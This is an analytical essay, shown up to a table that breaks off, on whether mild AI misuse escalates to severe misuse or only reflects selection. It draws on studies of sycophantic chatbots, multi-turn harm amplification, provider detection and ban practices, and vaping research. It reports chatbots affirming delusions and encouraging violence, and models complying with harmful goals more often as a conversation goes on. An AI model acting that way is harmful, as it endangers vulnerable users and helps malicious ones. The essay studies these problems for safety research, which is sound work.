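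Profiting from mild misuse can also encourage severe misuse. If the fake reviews bring in customers, the user has more reason to try again and may feel more confident about a bigger fraud. Users who profit should then go further than users who made the same request and gained nothing. But competent people tend to profit more and are also better equipped for severe misuse, so this pattern could appear even if profit had no effect. Cases where luck decided the outcome are more informative, such as when a review site happened to delete one batch of fake reviews and miss another. An AI provider would rarely know about these cases.

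Reward could also keep people at mild misuse. Someone earning a steady income from fake reviews has little reason to take up ransomware and risk prison. The mechanism most directly predicts more of the same misuse. Predicting worse misuse requires a further assumption, such as falling profits or a growing appetite for money.

### Habituation and company

Habituation means that a person reacts less strongly to something after repeated exposure. A user who asks for violent stories because they are exciting may lose interest in mild ones after a month and ask for something more extreme. This could apply to people who want the material for its own sake, but it explains fraud poorly, because a fraudster does not write emails for excitement.

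If habituation causes escalation, severity should rise in small steps, in proportion to how much the person has consumed, and fall back after a long break. A person who always preferred extreme material should instead ask for it as soon as it seems available. The nearest evidence, from video, does not favour habituation. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) report in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that studies tracking real YouTube users for months found that, on average, their consumption of radical content did not increase over time or during long sessions. The average could hide a minority whose consumption did increase, and political videos may differ from violent fiction.

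People who misuse AI also meet one another. A user looking for a better way to write fake reviews may join a group whose members trade stolen passwords. There the user may find practical help and people who regard theft as normal. The equivalent in drug research is the marijuana dealer who also sells cocaine. Oxford University Press mentions research suggesting that peers may affect the progression of drug use more than early use of a gateway drug does.

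If associating with other misusers causes severe misuse, it should follow contact with the group, and mild misusers who work alone should progress to it less often. Members of a group should also take up the same new misuse at about the same time. A more capable model can also make many users change at once, but it would affect people outside the group too. However, people choose their company, so someone who joins a group of thieves may already have wanted to steal. Contact with the group counts as escalation only if the earlier misuse helped lead to that contact.

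### Refusals and bans

A refusal or a ban might make a user angry enough to do something worse, or it might frighten the user into stopping. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes both reactions on a small scale, with users either pushing harder or ending the interaction when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. But pushing harder within a conversation is very different from committing a more serious offence a month later, and trials of warnings are a better guide to which reaction is more common.

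If punishment makes people worse, users the provider catches should go on to more severe misuse than equally inclined users it misses. But comparing caught and missed users in ordinary records would be misleading, because detection systems and reviewers tend to catch the more serious offenders. Those users would probably have gone further anyway, so punishment would seem to backfire even if it had no effect.

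Users can also switch accounts or services, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did by opening a second ChatGPT account after a ban. Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention research on the shutdown of Parler, a right-wing social media site. As selection predicts, the shutdown had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall, because they found it elsewhere on the web. Switching becomes part of an escalation when the new service permits something that the old one prevented. If a banned user finished the ransomware using a model with no safeguards, the fake reviews would have contributed to the ransomware by getting the user banned, and a different response from the provider might have prevented it.

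### Agreement from the model

Unlike a drug, a chatbot replies to what people tell it. Someone who describes a grievance and a vague wish for revenge may be told that the anger is justified and come away more certain. This seems most likely to affect people who are isolated, furious or losing touch with reality. It probably matters less for people who fake reviews for money, since they don't need encouragement. If chatbots do have this effect, similar users should develop differently depending on how agreeable their chatbot is, and the difference should shrink if the provider replaces an agreeable model with one that argues back.

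*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the most detailed records of such conversations, 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labeled the messages and classed more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages as *sycophantic*, meaning that they flattered or affirmed the user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in the next three messages.

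The researchers checked by hand every message labelled as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 percent of these cases. The paper says in one passage that they encouraged it in 17 percent of cases, but elsewhere puts the figure at a third. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the rate of discouragement. Either rate would be alarming in a product so many people use.

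But Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm, many of them through a support group, and left out logs that showed no delusions. Their sample therefore includes nobody who received the same flattery and was unaffected. It can show what these conversations were like, but not how often agreement harms people or whether the 19 users would have become deluded without it. The user also influences the chatbot, since a deluded user gives it more delusions to agree with.

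Researchers can hold the person constant by simulating the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and language models playing people with conditions such as psychosis and depression. The chatbots' replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. They were significantly less concerning when the simulated user had the same aims but was mentally healthy, and intervening early in a conversation reduced the later risk. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a similar test of the companion chatbot Replika, about two-thirds of the harmful replies reinforced an intention to do something risky that the simulated user had already stated. Neither study could measure whether a real person would have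 acted differently.

Experiments with real people are rarer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes one, a four-week study in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes measured, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. As with frequent marijuana use, heavy use may have been a sign of existing problems rather than their cause.

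### How much severity the model adds

A model can also contribute by giving more dangerous help than it should. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) tested three models on 132 harmful goals, first in a single request and then over a conversation with a simulated malicious user. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model produced harmful content.

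| Model | Single request | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85 | 86.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 42.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00 | 14.39 |

A conversation contains several replies, any of which might be harmful, so some increase would occur by chance. For Llama, four independent replies with a 9.85 percent risk each would give a total risk of about 34 percent, far below 86 percent. The models were more compliant in conversation than chance would explain. All three models are small, and stronger ones may behave differently.

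The simulated user had the severe goal from the first message, so these results don't show that conversations lead people to adopt such a goal. To test for escalation, researchers would have to start with people who had no severe goal and see whether any developed one.

The study suggests how a model could give a willing user a new opportunity. In 63.7 percent of the scenarios, the model mainly contributed knowledge or skill that a novice lacked. Guo and colleagues trained a second model to monitor the conversation and steer the first model, which cut the harmful share for GPT-5-mini from 14.39 to 0.76 percent. The user's goal stayed the same, so the drop came entirely from the change to the system.

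In a single exchange, a model's reply is usually less severe than the prompt. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people label 1,250 prompts and the replies from two OpenAI models on the same four-point scale in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61 percent of cases, equally severe in 36 percent and more severe in 3.2 percent, or 40 cases. The researchers call those 40 cases escalation, but they are comparing a reply with its prompt, not measuring a change in a person's behaviour.

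In 32 of the 40 cases, the labellers had rated the prompt safe. That is about 8 percent of the safe prompts, calculated from the paper's other figures. Some users may therefore encounter harmful material they did not ask for, and habituation could begin there. But 29 of the 32 replies reached only the lowest harmful level, and none reached the highest. The rates would differ in real use, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity and the team switched off the content filters.

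### Replaying a user's history

All these studies have to separate what the system does from what the person wants. For YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly did this with automated accounts they call *counterfactual bots*. They began with the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from that history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the first recommended video.

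The researchers scored how partisan the videos were and subtracted:

*preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched*

On average, the rule-following accounts ended up with videos that were less partisan than the person's. If the recommendations had been pushing people towards extremes, those videos should have been more partisan. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The experiments ran in early 2023, after YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so they can't show what the older system did.

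Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them later. Comparing real viewers with the bots showed that YouTube's recommendations were not responsible. After such a burst, the real viewers continued with more partisan videos than the bots that followed the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in the viewer's preferences.

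That conclusion doesn't explain what changed the preferences. The viewer may have become angrier about politics for unrelated reasons and then watched the videos (selection), or the videos may have made the viewer angrier (escalation). The subtraction counts both as "preference". The rules also don't account for people looking for particular videos among their recommendations. If YouTube offers one extreme video among thirty moderate ones, a person looking for it will usually find it, but an account choosing at random will usually miss it.

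In an equivalent experiment with a chatbot, researchers would give a model the same new request many times, half the time after a clean history and half after a history of mild misuse, and compare how often and how fully it helped. The two histories should match in length and subject, because a long conversation about restaurants might affect the reply even if the user never asked for a fake review.

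*DailySafe* (2026), a study of everyday hazards, is the closest existing test. In 60 cases, it changed one earlier user message to either keep or remove a danger, and left the final request the same. In one case, a user who earlier gave their vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. Four models went along with such plans in 3 to 17 percent of trials when the danger remained, and in 71 to 85 percent when it was removed. This shows that models can treat the same request differently because of something the user said earlier.

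A history of mild misuse contains both the user's requests and the model's replies, and either could affect what happens next. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two using recorded conversations about ordinary tasks. They kept the user's messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the last message again. Across 2,973 conversations, performance rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same substitution in a misuse history would show whether a model becomes more willing to help because it has already helped.

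A history of mild misuse could make a model either more agreeable or more suspicious. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users, and the models tended to become more agreeable. With a stored profile of the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro's measure of excessive agreement rose by 45 percent. But a model that notices earlier fraud may become more suspicious, which is partly the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries. The effect of earlier misuse may also fade. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues switched accounts from far-right to moderate videos, far-right suggestions largely disappeared from YouTube's sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on its homepage, especially after a longer far-right history. A chatbot with a long memory might likewise react to old misuse for longer than one that sees only the current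 conversation.

Replay would measure only the system's share of any escalation. Suppose severe misuse requires the user to ask for help and the model to give it. Let *a* be the chance that a particular user asks and *c* the chance that the model then helps, with a subscript 1 if the mild misuse happened and 0 if it did not. The effect of the mild misuse on that user is

*p₁ − p₀ = a₀(c₁ − c₀) + (a₁ − a₀)c₁*

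The first term is the increase that would occur even if the person had not changed, and the second is the increase that depends on the person becoming more likely to ask. Suppose, for illustration, that mild misuse raises the chance of asking from 2 to 3 percent and the chance of getting help from 10 to 15 percent. The chance of severe misuse then rises from 0.2 to 0.45 percent. Of that 0.25-point increase, 0.1 points come from the system alone and 0.15 from the change in the person. Researchers can use replay to estimate the chances of getting help, but they would have to follow real users to estimate the chances of asking, which depend on what people go on to ask for.

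## How account records distort the sequence

The invented service with 100,000 users caught every violation and banned nobody, so its records matched what people had done. Real providers miss a lot of misuse and watch some users more closely than others. Researchers studying what users go on to request have to work from these providers' records, which can show a false progression or miss a real one.

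### From a message to an entry in the record

When someone asks a chatbot for twenty fake restaurant reviews, the provider records a violation only if it notices the request. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists several detection methods: classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, comparison of files with known illegal ones, and reports from other people.

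Microsoft describes how it detects and penalizes abuse of Azure OpenAI, which lets businesses build products on OpenAI's models. A classifier rates the severity of harmful prompts and replies, and a second program looks for suspicious patterns across the customer's activity. An AI model usually checks a sample of the flagged material, and a human may step in when that model isn't confident enough. If the checks confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

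Even the first of these steps is unreliable. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two standard classifiers for toxic language over users' messages in about a million real conversations. One flagged 8.12 percent and the other 6.05 percent, but both flagged only 3.73 percent. When the team read messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier had missed many that the other caught. Most of the toxic messages were sexual, so the error rates for fraud or malware could be quite different.

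A provider's chance of catching misuse often depends on what it has already caught the same user doing. This is a bigger problem than classifiers missing misuse at random, which would leave incidents out of the record but roughly preserve the overall pattern.

### Closer scrutiny after a first flag

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, may make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and reverse this after a period with few or no violations, according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, says that OpenAI may delay its replies to a suspected user while it runs additional checks. According to Microsoft, human reviewers can open an Azure customer's prompts only when the system has already flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern.

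These are sensible ways to use limited attention, but they can create an apparent progression even when users' behavior hasn't changed. Suppose that 1 percent of users commit severe misuse in any month, both before and after their first flag for something mild. The provider detects 20 percent of severe misuse on accounts it has never flagged and 80 percent on previously flagged accounts.

| | Actual severe misuse | Share detected | Recorded severe misuse |
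|---|---|---|---|
| Before a first flag | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| After a first flag | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| After a first flag, if a warning halves misuse | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

Recorded severe misuse quadruples after the first flag, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Comparing each user with their own past doesn't correct this, because the detection rate changes within the same account. In the last row, the flag came with a warning that cut severe misuse by half, but the recorded rate still doubled. The warning would therefore appear to have backfired to a provider relying on its records.

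In general,

*recorded change = change in behaviour × change in detection*

where each change is the rate after the flag divided by the rate before it. A provider can calculate the left side from its records. To find the change in behaviour, it also needs to know how much its detection improved, and it can't learn that from the cases it detected.

Closer scrutiny can even make a user who started with severe misuse appear to have started with mild misuse. Suppose a user attempts ransomware in January, asks for fake reviews in March and attempts ransomware again in June. If the provider always catches the fake reviews and otherwise detects misuse at the rates above, it has an 80 percent chance of missing the January attempt and an 80 percent chance of catching the one in June. The record will therefore show a move from mild to severe misuse 64 percent of the time.

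The real difference in detection rates may be smaller than the invented one. Anthropic applies the more sensitive filters to repeat violators, so an increase in recorded misuse would come after several flags rather than after the first. But these filters should also flag more harmless messages, so the record would include more violations the user never committed.

### Labels that depend on history

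Microsoft scores how serious potential abuse is based partly on how often harmful content appears and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules, make a high score more likely. A customer who keeps sending the same kind of prompt could therefore get a higher score without asking for anything worse.

Using earlier violations to help determine a later score is reasonable for enforcement, because persistence is evidence of intent. But it makes research circular, because the earlier violations will then seem to predict a score they helped determine.

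Penalties also depend on an account's history, so measuring severity by penalty instead of score doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI considers past or repeat violations when it chooses a penalty. It also describes a fixed procedure for organisations that use GPT-5 through its programming interface: an organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. Under this procedure, every organisation that loses access will have had a warning first.

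### Records that end early

A ban ends an account's record, and severe misuse is more likely to lead to a ban. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that OpenAI usually responds to problematic content in ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the reply, and bans accounts for egregious behaviour in a small number of cases. Someone who starts by faking reviews will therefore often keep the account long enough to do something worse, while someone who starts with ransomware will probably lose it before faking any reviews.

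In the example with 100,000 users, 10 percent of the high-liability users committed severe misuse first. If the provider had banned them immediately, none would have gone on to commit a mild violation on the same account. A researcher would then see every account with mild and severe violations in different months go from mild to severe.

Bans can also hide people who would have moved on to severe misuse. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 mild violators, or 5 percent, would do so if no one were banned. Reviewers judge intent fairly well, so the 100 people they ban include 30 of those 50. Among the 900 who remain, only 20, or 2.2 percent, commit severe misuse. That rate is accurate for the users the provider kept, but it greatly understates the rate without bans. Statistical corrections for this censoring depend on knowing why each record ended.

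A ban doesn't always indicate misuse. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one ground for a ban, alongside repeated violations and other breaches of its terms. A study that treated every ban as severe misuse would misclassify people who had only signed up from an unsupported location.

### One person with two accounts, and one account with many people

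When a banned user opens a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, the provider may see a new user whose first offence was severe. OpenAI says that after a bannable offence it may also ban the user's other accounts. If a serious offence prompts the search for other accounts, a provider will know most about the accounts of its worst users and little about those of someone who only fakes reviews from three accounts. A study that used only accounts linked this way would find longer histories for severe users than for mild ones.

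Shared accounts cause the opposite error. Anthropic's warnings to businesses that use its API depend on violations across the business's entire account, which may serve thousands of customers. If one customer fakes reviews in January and another writes ransomware in June, the account's record moves from mild to severe misuse even though neither customer did.

OpenAI lets developers attach a *safety identifier* to each request. This code stands for one person and is usually a scrambled username or email address. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, identifiers are optional, and developers can send a session code instead for visitors who have not logged in. Someone who visits twice without logging in could then look like two people.

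Account theft can produce an especially misleading record. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic has said some misuse involved stolen business credentials. An account with a stolen password might go from years of harmless work to severe misuse overnight.

### Changes in rules, classifiers and models

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than sixteen times as many. Misuse may have grown, but the number of users, the detection methods and the rules may also have changed. The 2025 page mentions only violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may use Claude for. The 2026 page adds the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

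Reviewers overturned the ban in about 3 percent of appeals in the earlier period and 11 percent in the later one. The later bans may have included more mistakes, although different kinds of people may also have been appealing. Either way, a user whose account stayed open through 2025 and was banned in 2026 did not necessarily do anything new.

A new classifier can have the same effect on a single account. *WildChat* used two classifiers, one of which flagged 6.05 percent of messages. If a provider had used only that one and then switched to the other, 54 percent of the second classifier's flags would have been on messages the first would have passed. Users who had always written such messages would have started to receive flags for them after the switch.

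Changing the model can alter the record even when the users and the classifier stay the same. Zhao and colleagues found that toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) likewise found less toxicity in replies from that month, while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same. Grading conversations by the model's replies would have made users appear to be behaving better, and after the release of a more capable model it might make them appear to be behaving worse.

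The mix of users also changes. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that people using Microsoft's Bing Copilot wrote increasingly complex messages over six months in 2024, but that the change in the user population was about three times as large as the change within individuals. Most of the population change came from newcomers, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start. The average severity of misuse on a service could rise in the same way without any user moving from mild to severe misuse.

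### Looking back from severe cases

A provider deciding what to do about someone who fakes reviews needs to know what share of mild violators become severe. Investigators, however, tend to start with the worst cases. They read the histories of ransomware users, find fake reviews and phishing emails, and conclude that most severe offenders began with mild violations. That may be true, but it doesn't show how many mild violators become severe.

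Suppose 90 of 100 severe offenders had an earlier mild violation. If the service has 1,000 mild violators, 9 percent of them became severe offenders. If it has 100,000, only 0.09 percent did. The statement that 90 percent of severe offenders began with mild violations is correct in both cases. To get from one percentage to the other, a researcher needs the total numbers of severe and mild offenders:

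*P(severe | mild) = P(mild | severe) × P(severe) / P(mild)*

where *P(severe | mild)* is the share of mild violators who become severe and *P(mild | severe)* is the share of severe offenders who had been mild violators.

Starting from severe cases also distorts the account histories. An investigator who reads everything a ransomware user wrote will find mild violations that the automated system missed. Nobody reads ordinary users' old messages with the same care, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate how unusual the severe offenders' pasts were.

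Deletion also makes the comparison harder. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. If an automated classifier flagged the conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven. A researcher who examines the account a year later could find the flagged conversations intact but many of the unflagged ones gone.

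### What a sound study would need

To avoid these errors, a study has to include users the provider never flagged and find out what they did. The most direct way is to review a random sample of users regardless of their history. In the fourfold example, a thorough review of random samples of previously flagged and unflagged users would find severe misuse among 1 percent of each group, and the apparent progression would disappear.

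Presumably, far fewer than 1 percent of users commit severe misuse. If one user in 10,000 does so in a given month, reviewers would have to examine 100,000 random users to find about ten cases. Researchers could find more cases by reviewing a larger share of flagged accounts than of unflagged ones, as long as they recorded the share reviewed in each group and weighted the results accordingly.

One version of one classifier, or reviewers using one set of written rules, should grade every conversation in the study without knowing the account's history or what the user did later. The provider's existing scores are a poor substitute, because different classifiers may have produced them under different rules. After two years, Anthropic may still have a conversation's score but not the conversation itself, in which case nobody can regrade it.

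The study also needs the dates on which the provider changed its rules, classifiers, models and review practices. Otherwise, a jump that affects every account in the same week could be mistaken for thousands of users escalating individually. Exact dates won't settle every case, because a rule and a model can change together. OpenAI, for example, says that its enforcement criteria may change with new model releases.

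Finally, researchers need to link accounts that belong to the same person and distinguish between people who share an account, and this intrudes most on privacy. A random audit already involves examining the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion. Linking accounts also gives researchers a longer and more revealing history of each person, including people who have good reasons to keep separate accounts, such as for work and health.

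Anthropic ran into this conflict in 2026. From June it required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including from business customers whose contracts had provided for no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Many businesses objected, especially in regulated industries, and Anthropic has since offered eligible customers a temporary option to use some of these models with no retention. Even 30 days would have been too short for the question here, since records of the fake reviews from January would have been deleted well before June.

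Automated review could reduce the intrusion. A model could grade a random sample of conversations and pass on only the grade and a coded identity, without any employee reading the conversations. Azure's automated reviewer already works without storing the prompts it checks, but it checks material that another system has flagged, not a random sample. Someone would still have to measure the reviewing model's mistakes, probably by reading conversations from users who had agreed to have them read.

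### What outsiders can study

No published study appears to follow individual AI accounts from mild to severe misuse and test whether escalation or selection explains the change. Providers hold the records such a study would need, and most public collections of conversations are unsuitable for one. The *Mass-Scale Analysis* notes that two well-known collections, LMSYS and ShareGPT, have no dates, and others cover periods too short to show change.

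WildChat is the best public option because it has dates and real requests, including many abusive ones. But it has no accounts, because Zhao and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models without registration. The closest substitute is a scrambled IP address. A person can have several addresses, sometimes within a single conversation, and a whole office can share one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed addresses that looked shared from a later version of the collection, which left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. That averages fewer than 1.4 conversations per address, so most addresses have little or no history to follow.

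Most research on WildChat therefore looks within single conversations. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) searched WildChat for messages that lead chatbots to flatter users or encourage emotional dependence.

A rough study of misuse might still be possible. Zhao and colleagues found users pasting in jailbreak prompts that circulate online, one of which appeared 3,903 times from an estimated 211 users. A researcher could check whether milder requests had come earlier from the addresses used to send these prompts. To avoid starting only from severe cases, the researcher would also have to follow every address from which someone made mild requests. The study would still miss some real sequences because users change addresses, and it would include some false ones because users share them. The collection also includes browser and device descriptions, which could help with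 both problems.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* is the nearest study, and its Copilot data identify people better, through logins and cookies. It followed about 12,000 users and found that their habits changed little. People who would become heavy users already wrote differently in their earliest conversations, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. This suggests that lasting differences between people explain most of the variation in ordinary use. The study is only weak evidence about misuse, because it classified tasks such as looking up facts and writing text, and its averages could hide a few users who changed a lot.

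## Following the same users over time

Over two months, selection and escalation produced identical tables for the 100,000 invented users. Following the same people for longer lets researchers find out what each person was like before their first mild misuse and compare that person's behavior in different months. Most published studies use only the information about what people were like beforehand.

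### Adjusting for measured differences

The most useful examples come from vaping research, because a large American survey called PATH follows the same people, with interviews about once a year. Sun, Mendez and Warner (2021), in *Is Adolescent E-Cigarette Use Associated With Subsequent Smoking?*, took teenagers who had never smoked, noted which had ever vaped, and checked a year later who had smoked even one puff. In the most recent pair of surveys, which covered 11,560 teenagers, 9.4 percent of those who had vaped went on to smoke, compared with 1.9 percent of those who had not. The *odds ratio*, the odds of smoking in the first group divided by the odds in the second, was therefore about 5.4.

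Sun and colleagues then added controls in four steps. The first step controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, parents' education, family income and school grades. The second added contact with tobacco users, such as parents and friends. The third added *susceptibility*, meaning that the teenager was curious about cigarettes or did not firmly rule out smoking one. The fourth added use of alcohol, marijuana and other tobacco products. The table shows the odds ratio after each step.

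| Surveys | Background | + tobacco users | + susceptibility | + other substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–15 | 5.55 | 4.98 | 3.34 | 2.09 |
| 2014–16 | 5.93 | 3.61 | 2.95 | 2.10 |
| 2015–17 | 5.53 | 3.77 | 3.16 | 2.25 |
| 2016–18 | 4.96 | 3.29 | 2.71 | 1.40 |
| 2017–19 | 4.07 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 1.35 |

The final figures in the last two rows are not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them, but they don't show that there is no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval around 1.35 runs from 0.84 to 2.16, which includes the 2.09 and 2.10 from the earlier surveys. Sun and colleagues suggest that vapers and vaping devices changed over those years, but some of the drop may be noise. The significant results don't establish escalation, because in the marijuana simulation selection alone left a doubled odds ratio even after adjustment for a nearly perfect measure of propensity.

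*The "Gateway" hypothesis*, the 2024 commentary, uses the bottom row of this table as evidence for common liability. Its author, Arielle Selya, works at Pinney Associates, a private consultancy, as does Floe Foxon, who co-wrote the paper calling for more flexible models. This affiliation is a reason to check the commentary against the original. The figures match, but Selya shows only the surveys with the lowest final odds ratio and omits the three earlier pairs in which the association remained after every control. Selya also writes that a pre-existing tendency "fully explains" later smoking, but an odds ratio of 1.35 with such a wide interval can't establish that. Sun and colleagues say that their results do not prove the common-liability theory.

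### Controls that may be effects

Supporters of the gateway hypothesis have a good reply to the shrinking odds ratios. Sun and colleagues measured the controls in the same survey as the vaping, so vaping may have caused some of them. A teenager who starts to vape may make friends who vape, become curious about cigarettes and try a hookah. Comparing that teenager only with others who have the same friends and curiosity removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Statisticians call this *over-adjustment*. The survey even included e-cigarettes in its list of tobacco products that friends used.

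Lee and Fry (2020), in *Further investigation of gateway effects using the PATH study*, had worried about this in their own earlier work, and used a third survey to avoid it. They took 8,260 young people who had not vaped by the first survey or smoked by the second. The controls came from the first survey, the vaping started between the first and second, and the smoking between the second and third. No control could then be an effect of vaping. Adjusting for 16 characteristics reduced the odds ratio from 5.60 to 3.27. To express how much of the association the controls explain, Lee and Fry calculate

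*share explained = (unadjusted odds ratio − adjusted odds ratio) / (unadjusted odds ratio − 1)*

which gives about 51 percent here. In their earlier analysis, with controls from the same survey as the vaping, the odds ratio fell from 5.70 to 1.85, and the share was 82 percent.

Over-adjustment doesn't explain all of the difference between 51 and 82 percent, because the safer controls were also a year out of date. A boy with no interest in tobacco at 13 may have become rebellious by 14, then started vaping and soon afterwards smoking. The first survey would have missed the change. When Lee and Fry updated the answers using later surveys, the odds ratio fell further, to 2.36, but the update brought back the risk of over-adjustment. They concluded that their results were stronger evidence than before of some causal effect, though its size was uncertain.

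Controlling for the first seven characteristics had already reduced the odds ratio to 3.25, and adding nine more of the same kind barely changed it. The first seven may have captured most of the selection, or the other nine may overlap with the first seven.

An AI provider would have to choose whether to compare only users who belong to the same online groups. If mild misuse leads to severe misuse by drawing users into those groups, this comparison may remove that effect. The provider should control for characteristics recorded before a user's first mild misuse, but someone who asks for fake reviews on the day they open an account has no earlier record.

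### What the 2025 reviews add

*Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies. All 28 of the large studies on starting to smoke were consistent with vapers being more likely to start, but the reviewers judged every large study of individuals to be at serious or critical risk of bias. By contrast, studies of whole populations mostly found less smoking where e-cigarettes were easier to get. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, one of the reviewers, told Healio that it was striking how much the results depended on the type of study (*Analysis suggests e-cigarette use may be linked to lower rates of smoking*, 2025).

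Golder, Hartwell and colleagues (2025), in *Vaping and harm in young people*, reviewed 21 earlier reviews of vaping and starting to smoke. All of them found an association, and most reported an odds ratio of around three. In the abstract, Golder and colleagues treat this consistency as support for a causal relationship, but in the discussion they acknowledge that researchers have not definitively established one. They are right to acknowledge this, because the reviews cited 323 studies in total, only 90 of them distinct, and studies that all fail to measure the same disposition will find similar associations whether or not vaping has any effect.

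Begh and colleagues found nine studies that compared teenagers with different levels of susceptibility to smoking, and in seven of them the association between vaping and smoking was strongest among the least susceptible. This seems to count against selection, because if vaping merely revealed who was going to smoke anyway, one might expect little association among teenagers who seemed unlikely to smoke, but selection could also produce this pattern. Ratios tend to be large where the starting risk is tiny, so if vaping identifies a few exceptions in a group where hardly anyone smokes, the ratio will be high without any causal effect.

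The reviews also mix very different outcomes. Most of the studies count a single puff as smoking, which is like counting one question about malware as an attempt to build it. *Association of Electronic Cigarette Use by US Adolescents* (Sun, Méndez and Warner, 2023) followed 8,671 teenagers for longer. Those who had vaped had higher odds of starting to smoke and still smoking two years later, but few teenagers did so, whether or not they had vaped. A provider studying escalation should report how many users commit severe misuse, and how persistently, alongside any ratio.

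### A model with a memory

Adjustment depends on measuring what people are like. The models that economists use try to separate state dependence from heterogeneity without measuring every relevant trait. A common version of Heckman's model is

*log-odds of misuse by user i in month t = αᵢ + βxᵢₜ + γyᵢ,ₜ₋₁*

where *yᵢ,ₜ₋₁* is 1 if the user misused the service in the previous month and 0 otherwise. The personal term *αᵢ* stands for everything lasting about the user, such as a willingness to cheat. Current circumstances, such as a lost job or access to a more capable model, go into *xᵢₜ*, and *β* is the strength of their effect.

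The number *γ* measures true state dependence. If *γ* is 0.7, having misused the service last month doubles a user's odds of misusing it this month, with disposition and circumstances held fixed. If *γ* is zero, people who misused the service last month may still be more likely to do so this month, but the dependence is spurious. It could come from lasting differences in *αᵢ* or from circumstances that persist for more than a month.

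### The order test

A third month of data gives a simple way to separate *γ* from *αᵢ*. Each user's record can be written as three digits, with 1 for a month with a mild flag and 0 for a month without one. A user flagged in January and February but not in March has the record 110.

If a user has a fixed chance *p* of a flag each month and flags don't affect one another, the chance of 110 is *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*). The chances of 101 and 011 are the same, because they are products of the same three numbers. This equality holds for every user, so it also holds for the total, whatever mixture of people uses the service, and the provider doesn't need to know anyone's propensity.

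In the invented service, 2 percent of users have a 30 percent chance of a mild flag each month and the rest have a 1 percent chance. Of 100,000 users, about 136 should show each pattern.

In the alternative version, all users are identical and their chance of a flag depends only on the previous month. To match the first two months of the selection version, 1.58 percent of users must be flagged in any month, and 12 percent of those must be flagged again the next month. A user who wasn't flagged last month has a 1.41 percent chance of a flag. The two versions agree on every pair of neighbouring months, but the alternative gives 167 users with 110, 20 with 101 and 167 with 011. Its flags cluster in neighbouring months because a month without one returns the user to the lower chance.

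| What produces the flags | 110 | 101 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between users | 136 | 136 | 136 |
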